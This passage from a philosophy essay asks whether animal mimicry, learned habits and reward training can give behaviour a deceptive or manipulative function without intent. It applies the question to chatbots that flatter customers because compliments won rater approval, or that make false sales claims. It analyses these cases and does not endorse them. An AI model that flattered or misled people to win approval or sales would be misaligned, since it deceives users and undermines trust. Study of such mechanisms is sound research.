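*Photuris* females benefit by harming *Photinus* males, and many biologists define deception as benefiting the deceiver and harming the deceived. Artiga and Paternotte think these effects are typical of deception but not required. White lies are still lies even though they benefit the listener and sometimes harm the liar, and so are malicious rumours that damage the reputations of both the victim and the person spreading them. Among animals, they mention Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it deceived him, even if we have no idea whether Nikkie lost anything by leaving Yeroen alone.

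Artiga and Paternotte could not find a real animal whose deception benefited its victim, so they used imaginary examples. Birch has since proposed a real one. Adult pied babblers, birds of the southern African savannah, give a "purr call" when they feed their young, and nestlings learn to associate the call with food by 14 days old. After the young leave the nest, adults also give the call in the minutes following a predator alarm, when they have no food to offer. The fledglings expect food, so they move towards the adult and away from the danger. In Birch's sense, the adults exploit the fledglings, but the fledglings benefit. Birch is less sure that the behaviour is altruistic, because nobody has shown that calling reduces the adult's own reproductive success.

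Fallis and Lewis defend the benefit requirement by counting benefits to the sender's genes. If an animal misleads its relatives and they survive as a result, copies of its genes survive too. This covers the babblers, but only by changing what "benefit" means. The adult bird itself may gain nothing from the call, so the claim becomes that the behaviour persists because of its effect on the fledglings, which is very close to saying that the behaviour has a function. Fallis and Lewis also concede that their framework may not capture people who intentionally deceive others without gaining anything themselves, although they regard such cases as unusual.

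The functional view can still explain why deceivers usually gain and victims usually lose. Traits generally spread because they help the animals that have them, and false representations generally lead to worse decisions. But the functional definition of deception doesn't require the deceiver to gain or the victim to lose, so it can apply to a chatbot that gains nothing from a sale.

### Is the male firefly misled?

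Fallis and Lewis also raise a more basic objection, which calls the firefly case itself into question. They say that a signal is misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. In the worked example, the flash makes them more accurate, because it correctly rules out an empty patch of grass and leaves a mate twice as likely as a predator, as before. The imitation did mislead males when it first evolved, because until then the flash had reliably indicated a mate. But once the males' responses have adjusted to the predators, Fallis and Lewis call the *Photuris* female sneaky but not deceptive.

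This conclusion is hard to accept, partly because biologists treat the firefly as a central case. A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay about the firefly, gives another reason. It describes a searcher looking for something that is equally likely to be in the north, south, east or west. Two thirds of the witnesses are honest, and the rest point in the direction opposite to the true one. The thing is in the north, and a dishonest witness says "south". The searcher should now give the south a probability of two thirds and the north one third. The probability given to the truth has risen from a quarter to a third, but the searcher goes south, away from the thing, as the witness wanted.

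Two standard ways of scoring accuracy give opposite results in this case. Under the logarithmic rule, which uses only the probability of the true state, the searcher's new probabilities are an improvement. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors for all four directions, and that total rises from 0.75 to about 0.89. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the rules, and Birch objects that biologists could hardly apply such measures in the field.

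Skyrms and Barrett offer a better solution by distinguishing the information a signal carries from its content. They take the content from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. A *Photinus* female and a *Photinus* male both want to find each other, so the flash between them means that a receptive *Photinus* female is present. When a *Photuris* female uses the flash, it has the same content, which is now false. If we instead took the flash to mean "a mate or a predator", it could never be false, and by the same reasoning a used-car salesman's opening claim could never be false either. Fallis and Lewis later changed their position, and in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) they give a new account of signal content that explains how mimicry misleads its victims after all.

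Martinez Merino (2019) raises a related objection in *Deception as cooperation*, which treats sender and receiver as jointly running a communication channel when their interests only partly agree. He shows that some perfectly cooperative ways of running it count as manipulative on functional theories, including those based on benefit, and on Skyrms's theory in particular. The objection is strong against Skyrms, who counts any shift towards a false state as misinformation, but weaker against Artiga and Paternotte's revised view, because a sender can leave something vague without causing a false representation.

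### From deception to manipulation

Several features of these accounts of deception also apply to manipulation. A history of selection can take the place of an intention in distinguishing a misleading practice from a mistake. The influencer does not have to gain, nor the victim end up worse off. Vladimir Krstić has also extended the functional analysis to deception among people.

Birch's idea of exploitation may apply best to AI, because it concerns what receivers do and does not require them to have false beliefs. It is often sensible to warm to people who appreciate us, since they tend to treat us well. If a chatbot's compliments persist because they trigger this response in customers whom nobody actually appreciates, the compliments exploit the response much as the *Photuris* flash exploits the male's response to a mate.

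False representation applies less well to chatbots. It describes the chatbot's lie about waterproofing but not its nightly messages, which work without copying anything. Mimicry is therefore a good model for deception but a poor one for pressure and guilt trips.

Biologists use the word "manipulation" too broadly for it to help here either. In Dawkins and Krebs's sense, even the honest *Photinus* female manipulates the male, since her flash evolved because of its effect on him. Biologists also say that parasites manipulate their hosts. One fluke makes the ant it lives in climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat them both. The fluke acts on the ant's body without sending it a message it could misread, and Artiga and Paternotte suggest that a full theory of deception may have to exclude such cases. If a drug in someone's drink made him buy a camera, we would likewise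 hesitate to call that manipulation in the ordinary sense.

A behaviour therefore has a manipulative function only if the past success that explains it came from a defective kind of influence, such as creating a false impression, exploiting a weakness or applying sheer pressure. Having the function of influencing others is not enough, since a good teacher's explanations may also persist because they change what pupils believe, but they do so by giving reasons.

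## Can learned behaviour have a misleading function that the agent does not intend?

A *Photuris* firefly inherits her false flash, but animals can also learn to mislead. Suppose a dog whines at the door when it needs the toilet, and its owner lets it into the garden, where it stays to play. Before long it whines when it only wants to play. The owner gets up because he wrongly thinks the dog needs the toilet. But the dog may have no idea what he thinks. It may have learned only that whining at the door leads to the garden.

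### Levels of deception

The dog example comes from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), which adapts a scale of deception from Mitchell and Thompson's 1986 book on deceit among animals. In passive deception, an animal misleads others by its appearance alone, as a stick insect does. In conditioned deception, an animal reacts to its circumstances, but an instinct or a learned habit is enough to explain the reaction, as with the dog or an opossum that plays dead when threatened. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts in order to affect someone else's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing.

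Mitchell's original scale separated instinct from learning. Courtland (2015), in *Detecting Animal Deception*, illustrates instinct with the anglerfish, which moves the worm-like lure on its head only when prey is near but never has to learn this. For learning, he describes a dog that limps when people are near because they have petted it more when its foot seemed hurt. Smith and colleagues merge the two categories because nothing in a language model clearly corresponds to the difference. The difference also matters little for function, since on Garson's theory trial and error can give a behaviour a function just as evolution can.

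It can be hard to tell a habit from an intentional tactic. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses a dog that wanted the chair its owner was sitting in. It scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let it out, it ran back and took the chair. The dog may have wanted him to believe that it needed to go out, but Dennett thinks it may only have learned that scratching makes him go to the door. He would be more impressed if it could get the same result in a new way, for instance by looking out of the window and growling. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what a whining dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that points to a habit.

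Courtland explains why such evidence is hard to get. An animal that often repeats a trick has probably learned it by trial and error, but a clever act seen only once may be chance. He therefore asks for experiments in which an animal repeatedly finds different ways to mislead others.

These tests help show what the dog understands, but not what the whine is for, which depends on why whining worked. If the owner gets up only for toilet trips, the whine got the dog extra playtime by giving the owner a false belief. If he would have let the dog out to play anyway, his false belief is a by-product, like the noise of a heart. The dog's habit has a misleading function only in the first case, and it has that function even if the dog has never considered what its owner believes.

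### Krstić's analysis of human deception

Philosophers usually hold that people can deceive each other only intentionally. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, argues that a misleading function is enough for people too. He builds on Artiga and Paternotte's functional definition of deception, and he explains his version with the western hog-nosed snake, which plays dead in front of predators. If M is a behaviour, C the context and F a result, his four conditions are:

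1. F is the result of M in C.
2. M produces F in C by misleading.
3. The function of M in C is to mislead.
4. Partly because of this function, M contributes to misleading someone.

Here M is playing dead, C is the presence of a predator, and F is that the predator goes away. Conditions 3 and 4 are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for deception. Conditions 1 and 2 normally explain why the behaviour exists. A snake that fools a passing hiker therefore deceives him, even if fooling hikers has never benefited snakes.

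Krstić's distinction between function and result also applies to ordinary fraud. A con artist tells someone that a distant uncle in Nigeria has left him a fortune, and asks for $10 to process it. The function of the lie is to create a false belief, and the money is the result. Either can happen without the other, since the victim may see through the story and pay anyway, or believe it but have no money.

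Following Garson, Krstić says that a behaviour's function is only its most proximal effect. Taken literally, this is awkward, because the first effect of a whine is a noise, not a false belief. But his analysis only requires that misleading someone be one of the effects that explain why the behaviour persists.

Krstić treats intention as one source of function among others. The con artist's lie, for example, has the function of misleading because he intends it to mislead. Krstić calls behaviour *deceptive* if its function in the context is to mislead, and calls people *deceitful* if they intend their behaviour to mislead. The con artist is deceitful and his lie is deceptive, while the dog's whining is probably deceptive without the dog being deceitful.

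The analysis also has to exclude mistakes. The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly believing it himself, and concluded that he had deceived his son unintentionally. Krstić replies that Mele misled him by mistake, because the function of a sincere report is to inform. Shakespeare's Juliet, by contrast, takes a drug to appear dead, and Romeo, who never receives the message explaining her plan, believes that she is. Krstić thinks she deceives Romeo without intending to, because the function of her pretence is to make people believe she is dead.

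An earlier version of the conditions did not mention context and called the result "beneficial". Adding context helps with behaviour that is sometimes honest, such as the dog's whine when it really needs the toilet. Dropping "beneficial" allows for self-deception that helps nobody. Krstić mentions parents who convince themselves that they are to blame for their child's death from leukaemia.

### Belladonna and the job interview

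In Renaissance Venice, some women used an extract of the poisonous plant belladonna to widen their pupils, because people thought this made the eyes beautiful. Modern studies have found that pupils widen most when people look at someone they find sexually exciting, and that men are most attracted to large pupils in women. Krstić infers that the extract worked by giving men the false impression that the woman was aroused. Creating this impression was the function of using the extract, but the women intended only the result, which was to look more attractive, since Krstić assumes that nobody at the time knew why wide pupils were attractive.

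If the facts are as Krstić describes them, this is a clear case of deception without the intention to deceive. But men may simply like wide pupils, as they may like blue eyes, without taking them as a sign of anything. The studies are about attraction, not about why the Venetian fashion lasted. If women copied it because other fashionable women had adopted it, any false impression was a by-product. The example shows how a practice could have a misleading function that nobody knows about, but it is less certain that this practice had one.

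Krstić's other main example is the advice not to "be yourself" in academic job interviews, but to present a calm, confident professional who knows just what the department needs. Few people who have recently finished a PhD are like that, so Krstić compares candidates who follow this advice to the *Photuris* female imitating a mate. They want only the job, but their behaviour has the function of misleading the committee. He attributes this to competitive pressure, citing a figure that only 3.5 per cent of people with PhDs secure an academic position.

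However, the pretence gets a misleading function only if it persists because it has misled committees. Competition for jobs isn't enough to ensure this, because a committee only chooses between candidates, and those it rejects may go on pretending. The pretence could persist because it misleads if a candidate goes to many interviews and keeps doing whatever seemed to impress people, or if successful candidates pass on the advice that worked for them.

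One could also object that everyone knows an interview is a performance. Krstić answers that people who give an actor an Oscar for playing a killer aren't judging whether he would be good at killing. But a hiring committee treats the performance as evidence of what the candidate is really like, so a candidate can mislead it by imitating qualities he lacks. This answer seems right, though it doesn't show that the candidate is unaware of what he is doing.

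### Is there a hidden intention?

Someone who accepts a known side effect of a plan may intend it *obliquely*. For example, a man who bombs a bus to kill his wife, knowing that the other passengers will die too, may obliquely intend their deaths even if he has nothing against them. Similarly, a candidate who goes ahead after realising that he can get the job only by misleading the committee could be said to intend to mislead it.

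Krstić answers that people can't intend an effect they don't know about, and he claims that most candidates don't realise they are being deceptive. He offers no evidence for this claim, which is hard to believe of people following advice not to be themselves. His answer works much better for belladonna, the case he uses in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) to show that people can deceive others without intending to.

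That article also describes a man who thinks he is great at his job although he often fails at it. He blames each failure on his boss's poor management, which makes him less anxious. It is hard to see how he could be following a plan to deceive himself, because he would have to know the plan to follow it and not know it to be fooled. If he fell into the habit of blaming his boss because the false explanation comforts him, the habit has a misleading function without any such plan. Mele would say that the man's wish to be good at his job has biased his reasoning. Krstić replies that bias alone would make the false belief a mistake, not a deception.

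In the book, Krstić also includes behaviour that people produce automatically, without consciously aiming even at the result. He suggests that human infants show more fear than their situation warrants because it gets them help, and he calls this trait deceptive. Infants probably have no hidden intention, but it is less clear that they mislead anyone. If a baby is really frightened, a parent who concludes that it is frightened is right. The parent is misled only if the fear also makes the danger seem greater than it is.

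### Is ordinary makeup deceptive?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that dressing up for a date or an interview tells people little about what someone is like from day to day, yet it would be odd to call it manipulation. Makeup may seem to pose a similar problem for Krstić's view, since he accepts that it can be deceptive when it is so subtle that the wearer seems to be wearing none. He says its function is typically to cause false beliefs about the wearer's looks and age, even if she wears it only because it is fashionable. He compares it to the colouring on some animals' heads that makes their horns look bigger.

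Whether this is right depends on why people keep wearing the makeup. Bright lipstick, which everybody can see, may persist because people like the colour. A cream that hides wrinkles may persist because it makes others think the wearer is younger, in which case it isn't absurd to say that its function is to mislead. This sounds absurd mainly because "deceptive" is usually an accusation, but Krstić uses the word without implying an intention. If he makes a mistake, it is to infer the function from the kind of product without looking at the history of its use.

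### Is the argument circular?

Krstić uses the belladonna and job interview cases to support his theory, but he also uses the theory to classify them as deception. He replies that other theories of animal deception classify them the same way. On theories like Skyrms's, they count as deception because the signals are false and regularly benefit their senders. On Birch's, they count because the signals exploit responses that are useful in other situations, such as a committee's habit of hiring people who seem ideal for the job. Krstić adds that each case has a parallel among animals.

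This reply only partly succeeds. The other theories give independent support, but they were all designed for animals, so none requires an intention. Someone who thinks human deception is essentially intentional could accept every comparison and conclude that biologists use the word "deception" in a different sense. The theories also rely on the same doubtful assumption that wide pupils give a false impression.

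But the disagreement is partly about the word "deception". A defender of the intention requirement can refuse to call the dog's whine deceptive and still agree that it persists because it gives the owner a false belief. That is enough to give the whine a misleading function. Mele's remark about the keys has no such function, since it misled his son only because Mele was wrong.

### Joan's presents

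Kate Manne's Joan, whose presents make her relatives feel guilty, need not mislead anyone. Manne explains the presents by an unconscious motive, but they could also have the function of causing guilt. Suppose the relatives call Joan out of guilt after each present, and she sends more presents when they call and fewer when nobody does. The habit would then persist because the presents cause guilt, which brings her attention. If the relatives called because the presents delighted them, the habit would not have this function, even if a cousin occasionally felt guilty.

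A defender of the intention requirement could point out that Joan wants attention, just as the dog wants to play. Perhaps wanting the result is enough of a motive, even if the person doesn't know how she brings it about. This is a reasonable way to describe both cases, but Garson's theory doesn't require this desire, since it allows even synapses to have functions.

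## Does machine training select behaviours in the way that gives them functions?

A dog can learn to whine because whining gets it into the garden, and a chatbot can learn to compliment people because compliments earn high ratings. On Garson's theory, trial and error gives a behaviour a function if the behaviour outlasts alternatives because of its effects. Unlike an evolving population, though, a chatbot is a single model with no offspring, and its training algorithm calculates how to change it instead of relying on chance variation. Several philosophers think training gives behaviours functions despite these differences, and the mathematics of learning gives their view some support.

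### One equation for both processes

Biologists often model selection with the replicator equation:

dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄)

Here p_i is the share of the population that belongs to type i, r_i is how well that type reproduces, and r̄ is the population average. The left-hand side is the rate at which the type's share changes. A type's share grows when it reproduces better than average and shrinks when it reproduces worse.

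We can apply the equation to a chatbot by letting p_i be the probability of a response and r_i its average reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera shop's chatbot compliments the customer in 10 per cent of its replies and answers plainly in the other 90 per cent. Raters approve of 80 per cent of the compliments and 60 per cent of the plain answers. The average approval is (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.62, so the share of compliments initially grows at a rate of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.62) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points per unit of time. The share of plain answers falls at the same rate. The length of a unit depends on the size of the training steps. Compliments gain faster until they make up half of the replies, then more slowly as fewer plain answers remain to be replaced.

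Whether a real algorithm follows this equation depends on how it measures its steps. In the simplest setting, the model has a number called a logit for each possible response, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Policy-gradient methods change the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The plain version measures a step by the change in the logits, while the natural-gradient version measures it by the change in the probabilities.

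Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compare the natural and plain gradients in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. With the natural gradient, each logit changes at the rate r_i − r̄, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation. With the plain gradient, each logit changes at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), and the extra p_i slows change in rare responses. In the camera example, the probability of a compliment would at first rise by only about 0.0032 per unit of time under the plain gradient, instead of 0.018. Compliments would take about three times as long to reach half of the replies, or nearly twelve times as long if they had started at 1 per cent.

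Hennes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a player wins by matching an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, a player trained with the plain gradient has almost stopped playing tails, so it adapts slowly.

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a version of the same correspondence for separate training steps. Each natural-gradient update multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its value, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With a step size of a quarter, the difference of 0.2 in approval would raise the odds of a compliment by about 5 per cent per update. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) studies a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm developers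 have often used to fine-tune language models. Its updates also take the form of the replicator equation as the steps become very small.

A process can match the equation without creating a function. The share of hard stones on an eroding beach also follows it, with survival in place of reproduction, but the stones' hardness has no function. To give a chatbot's behaviour a function, training must also meet Garson's requirement of a population whose members draw on a shared resource.

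### What competes inside a single model?

The lack of a population seems a more serious problem than the lack of offspring, which Garson's theory allows. One answer is the "population-policy equivalence", which *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits to Bloembergen and colleagues. A model that gives a compliment with a probability of 10 per cent is mathematically like a population in which 10 per cent of the members always give one. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber make a similar comparison in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). In their simple model of learning, each success adds weight to the response that produced it, and they treat the weights as the proportions of different types in a population.

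This justifies using the same mathematics for both, but we still need to identify the members of the chatbot's population. They can't be individual replies, because a reply doesn't persist after the chatbot gives it. The better candidates are the model's dispositions to give one kind of reply or another to the same kind of question. These persist throughout training, growing stronger or weaker.

Such dispositions may compete for opportunities to reply. A response can be rewarded only when the model gives it, and each plain answer takes up an occasion on which the model could have given a compliment. On this reading, the dispositions are more like Garson's two mice running for one food pellet than like hard and soft stones on a beach. The fact that their probabilities must add up to one isn't enough to show competition, since the shares of hard and soft stones must too. The limited opportunities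 are also part of the reason why the plain gradient is slow to reinforce rare responses, because a response that the model gives one time in ten has few chances to be rewarded. Developers can reduce the competition by having the model write several replies to the same prompt, but they can't score every possible reply.

Larger patterns of behaviour can compete in the same way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a mixture of two patterns, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. Apart from the labels, the two sets of questions are identical. After training on 1,500 example transcripts, the model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

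The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only, and it came to answer only as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions. The same thing happened with larger models, and when the patterns differed in the language the model reasoned in, English or Chinese, rather than in the name it gave.

In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* answering A questions, but only selection *of* the name Alice and of her refusals. The reward did not depend on the name, and this stage of training included no B questions. Refusals of B questions became more common because they belonged to the same pattern as the rewarded answers, just as the smallest balls in Sober's toy happened to be green. Barzdukas and colleagues do not discuss functions, and they built the two rival patterns deliberately, so an ordinary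 chatbot may not contain patterns that are as clearly separated. But the experiment shows that rewards can make one lasting pattern displace another within a single model.

They also prove that under the plain gradient, if two patterns earn the same top reward, whichever starts out more common pulls further ahead, whereas the replicator equation would keep the ratio between them constant. This result should make us cautious about inferring functions from success.

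Suppose a chatbot gives warm, honest answers 60 per cent of the time, flattering ones 1 per cent of the time and curt ones 39 per cent of the time. Raters approve of 80 per cent of both the warm and the flattering answers, but only 60 per cent of the curt ones. Under the replicator equation, flattery would become more common. Under the plain gradient, it would at first become rarer, although raters like it better than the average answer. If the starting rates of flattery and honest warmth had been swapped, flattery would have become dominant instead. In that case, its effect on raters would explain why it displaced curt answers, but not why it displaced honest warmth.

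### Does it matter that training has a direction?

Mutations are random in the sense that they are no more likely to occur when they would be useful, whereas machine training changes a model's parameters in the direction that improves its score. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) call this the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but argue that it is irrelevant to function. In both cases, they say, optimisation creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

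Their conclusion seems right, but this reason would also make an engineer's careful planning of a machine count as selection, which it isn't. The engineer also has a goal and can say when the machine is failing. A better reason is that the selected-effects theory is about why a trait persists, and doesn't require the variants to arise by chance. One of an infant's cries can persist because it brings the father, even if the cries aren't random.

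The source of the direction also matters. In reinforcement learning, it comes from the scores of replies the model has already given, so the algorithm doesn't need to predict that people will like compliments.

Natural selection also has a direction, even though mutations are random. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) explains that in some special cases the replicator equation is a natural gradient, so the population changes in the direction that raises its average fitness fastest.

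Some algorithms depart from trial and error by training a second network to estimate how much reward a response will bring, then using these estimates to update the model. A kind of compliment could then become more likely because the second network overestimates its reward, before it has pleased anyone. At that point it would be like a new mutation that selection has not yet acted on, and it might not even be useful. It could have the function of pleasing people only after its success in pleasing them had helped to keep it.

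### Credit goes to parameters

A chatbot's flattery, like everything else it writes, depends on a great many parameters that also contribute to other kinds of reply. When raters approve of a compliment, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters that helped to produce it, so one could argue that training selects parameters rather than behaviours. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves assign functions to arrangements of parameters, according to how those arrangements help reduce the model's errors.

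But animals also inherit hearts only indirectly, through genes that help to build them, and those genes spread because the hearts pump. Grzankowski and colleagues use the biologist and philosopher David Hull's distinction between *replicators*, such as genes, which get copied, and *interactors*, such as organisms, which deal with the world and so determine which replicators succeed. Parameters can play a role like that of genes, even though training adjusts them instead of copying them, while people read and reward the replies. So the fact that the algorithm changes parameters does not prevent the replies from having functions.

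Rewarding one behaviour can change others, which makes functions harder to identify. The simple model with a separate logit for every response leaves this out. In a neural network, an update that makes compliments about photographs more likely may also make compliments about poems more likely, even though nobody has rated a compliment about a poem. If both come from a general disposition to compliment people on their work, that disposition may have the function of pleasing them, and the compliments about poems are new uses of it. If the same update also makes the chatbot use more exclamation marks, which raters neither like nor dislike, the exclamation marks do not have that function.

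A similar problem arises within a single reply. Suppose the chatbot explains correctly which camera to buy and adds a compliment. If one score covers the whole reply, the compliment gets some of the credit for the explanation. This may even out over many replies if the chatbot also gives equally good explanations without compliments. But if it adds compliments only to its best explanations, the ratings won't separate their effects, and compliments could become more common even if nobody likes them.

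### Why philosophers think training gives functions

Much of the philosophical work on functions in AI is about agency or meaning, not manipulation. According to teleosemantic theories, an internal state or a word represents something partly because of its function. If a frog's visual state has the function of helping it catch flies, the state is inaccurate when it leads the frog to snap at a speck of dirt. To apply such a theory to a chatbot, one has to show that training can give functions to its internal states or outputs.

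In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) starts from the idea that a history of learning or selection can set standards for what a thing does. One example is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet assigned probabilities to the categories for each image, and the training algorithm used the correct label to adjust the network's parameters. Parameter settings that led from images of pandas to the answer "panda" tended to survive. Butlin holds that AlexNet has the function of classifying images but has no goals and is not an agent, just as a heart has a function without being an agent.

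He contrasts AlexNet with a system that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Its actions affected what it saw next, and its training could favour an action for making a later reward possible. The algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of how much reward will follow if the system takes action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate up or down according to

R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

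Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′,a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a shop's chatbot learns in this way and gets a reward only when it makes a sale. A compliment earns no immediate reward, but it puts the customer in a mood in which the best next message has an estimated value of 0.5. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for the compliment is 0.2, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.25. The estimate for the compliment goes up, so the chatbot becomes more likely to choose it, because it can lead to a sale later.

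Butlin thinks that only systems with this sort of history have goals. A manipulative function doesn't require a goal, so AlexNet's more modest status would be enough for one. But his distinction affects which functions a chatbot's behaviour can acquire. If raters score each reply separately, compliments can become more common only through their effect on how raters judge the replies containing them. If the reward comes at the end of a long conversation, compliments can also become more common because they make the customer easier to persuade several messages later.

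Others disagree about whether to call training a form of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it a kind of artificial selection, because arrangements of parameters that reduce error are more likely to survive. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are less sure that training is the relevant kind of selection. They suggest that a model is selected at least to the extent that other artefacts are, because its makers choose its design. But they don't think the argument depends on this, because on some leading theories learning is enough to give something a function.

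*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) relies on one such theory, by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea describes three processes that can stabilise a way of behaving, and so determine what counts as success for it: natural selection, contributing to an organism's own survival, and learning from feedback. Garson can count learning from feedback as selection, while Shea lists it separately, but both allow it to give a behaviour a function, so for present purposes the dispute is largely about terminology.

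### Predicting text is not the same as pleasing people

If training gives behaviours functions, different stages of training give different functions. In pre-training, the model is rewarded for predicting human text, whether or not the text is true. Williams illustrates this by imagining that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but that the news has not spread. Most people still complete the sentence "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", so a model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds at predicting text, although the answer is no longer true.

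The same reasoning applies to flattery. Suppose that compliments open 10 per cent of salespeople's replies in the training text. The usual measure of error is lowest when the model also gives compliments a probability of 10 per cent. If q is their frequency in the text and p is the model's probability for them, training adjusts their logit in proportion to q − p. This makes compliments more likely if the model produces them too rarely and less likely if it produces them too often. The calculation does not include customers' reactions. When the reward is approval, by contrast, training keeps making compliments more likely as long as they earn more approval than the average reply, whatever their frequency in human writing.

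A model can learn manipulative phrases in pre-training by imitation, without any selection for their influence on the people who will read its replies. If people kept writing flattering sales patter after it had stopped working, a model trained to predict text would still learn it. And if a new kind of flattery worked perfectly but nobody had ever written it down, pre-training would not select it for its success.

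A pre-trained model might still learn much about what influences people, because this improves its predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello without being told the rules. A separate classifier could infer the state of the board from the model's internal activity with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent, and when researchers altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Similarly, keeping track of how flattered a customer is may help a model predict what a good salesman will write next. But an internal state that does this would have the function of improving predictions about the salesman, not yet that of making anyone buy a camera.

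Pre-training might also give a phrase a manipulative function by copying it from people. Salespeople may have kept using a flattering phrase because it worked on customers, and on Millikan's theory a copy can have the function of the things it descends from. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses her theory to argue that a chatbot's words have meaning without the chatbot intending anything. The model reproduces words because of how people have used them, so its words belong to the same line of descent. By this reasoning, a manipulative phrase could also keep its function when the model reproduces it. This is plausible for a stock phrase that salespeople kept because it worked, but much less so for compliments in general, which people give for many other reasons. Even the stock phrase would get its function from the salespeople's experience with customers,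 not from anything the model's training selected for.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning does not always reward effects on people. A model trained on examples of ideal replies is again learning to match text. When a model is rewarded for solving a mathematics problem and a program checks the answer, pleasing someone with a compliment does not increase the reward. Training can begin to select for effects on people when the reward depends on how people respond.

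Philosophers have mostly seen such feedback as a way for chatbots to acquire the function of giving true or appropriate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that raters often have instructions to favour honest answers, so a reply's accuracy affects its reward. Williams argues that fine-tuning on human feedback selects against unsuitable answers because they are unsuitable, which training to predict text does not do. Butlin and Viebahn (2024), in *AI Assertion*, hold that an AI system can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing something and others can sanction it. They think models without fine-tuning fail the first condition, but models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it.

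These arguments are convincing only to the extent that raters can tell which answers are true. Training reinforces the answers that raters approve of, so a false answer becomes more likely if it sounds right to them, and a surprising truth becomes less likely if they reject it. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge this pressure when they describe models as trained "to tell people what they want to hear". The same kind of training history that could give one answer the function of informing people could give another the function of flattering them.

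Often no person sees the reply that earns the reward. In the procedure that Williams describes, human reviewers compare pairs of replies, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Its ratings then guide the chatbot's training, so compliments could spread at this stage without pleasing anyone. If the reward model rates compliments highly because earlier ones pleased the reviewers, their effect on people still helps explain why they spread. But if the high ratings come from an error in the reward model, that effect does not explain the spread, and the compliments have not acquired the function of pleasing people.

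Grindrod agrees that predicting text does not give a model functions that involve the world, since a model could become very good at predicting an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. But he doubts that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal further procedure, makes the difference between meaningless and meaningful output. Pre-training is responsible for most of what makes these models impressive, and GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on many language tasks before it was fine-tuned itself.

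This is a reasonable worry about meaning, but a much weaker objection to manipulative functions. Whether a behaviour has a function depends on why it persists, not on how much of the system's ability came from the same stage of training. Grzankowski and colleagues compare fine-tuning to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40, by contrast, was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem not to have changed the basic formula to improve it for that purpose. They therefore conclude that WD-40 has not acquired the function of lubricating.

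The changes to Play-Doh were small compared with the work of inventing it, but they were made *for* play. Fine-tuning can likewise be a small part of a chatbot's training and still explain one of its habits. A model might open 10 per cent of its replies with a compliment after pre-training and 94 per cent after training on human approval. It would have learned how to flatter from human writing, but it may flatter in nearly every reply because the raters liked it.

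## When does a trained behaviour have a manipulative function?

If a chatbot compliments people because compliments won approval in training, the compliments have the function of pleasing people. Whether that function is manipulative depends on how the compliments please people, so a definition has to specify the kind of influence as well as the kind of training history.

### Why the behaviour occurs

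Pepp and colleagues, who described the cases of Jane and Daniel, add a condition to influence-based definitions of manipulation. A behaviour's influence on someone is manipulation only if the behaviour occurs partly because it tends to have that influence.

This condition excludes accidental influence. Jane's fear of cracks does not explain why there was mud on the pavement, and Daniel's longing does not explain why the stranger looks the way he does. The same influence could meet the condition if a bar owner had hired the stranger to walk past because he looks like Daniel's former partner, since his effect on Daniel would then explain why he was there. Intention is therefore one way to meet the condition, and training may be another. If an algorithm shows videos of insurrection because similar videos kept even disgusted people watching, the videos' effect on viewers partly explains why they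 appear.

The condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, because the influence must also be defective. A shop's chatbot may mention that a battery lasts nine hours because saying so tends to convince customers of it. That tendency explains the remark, so the condition is met, but the remark is true and gives customers a reason to buy.

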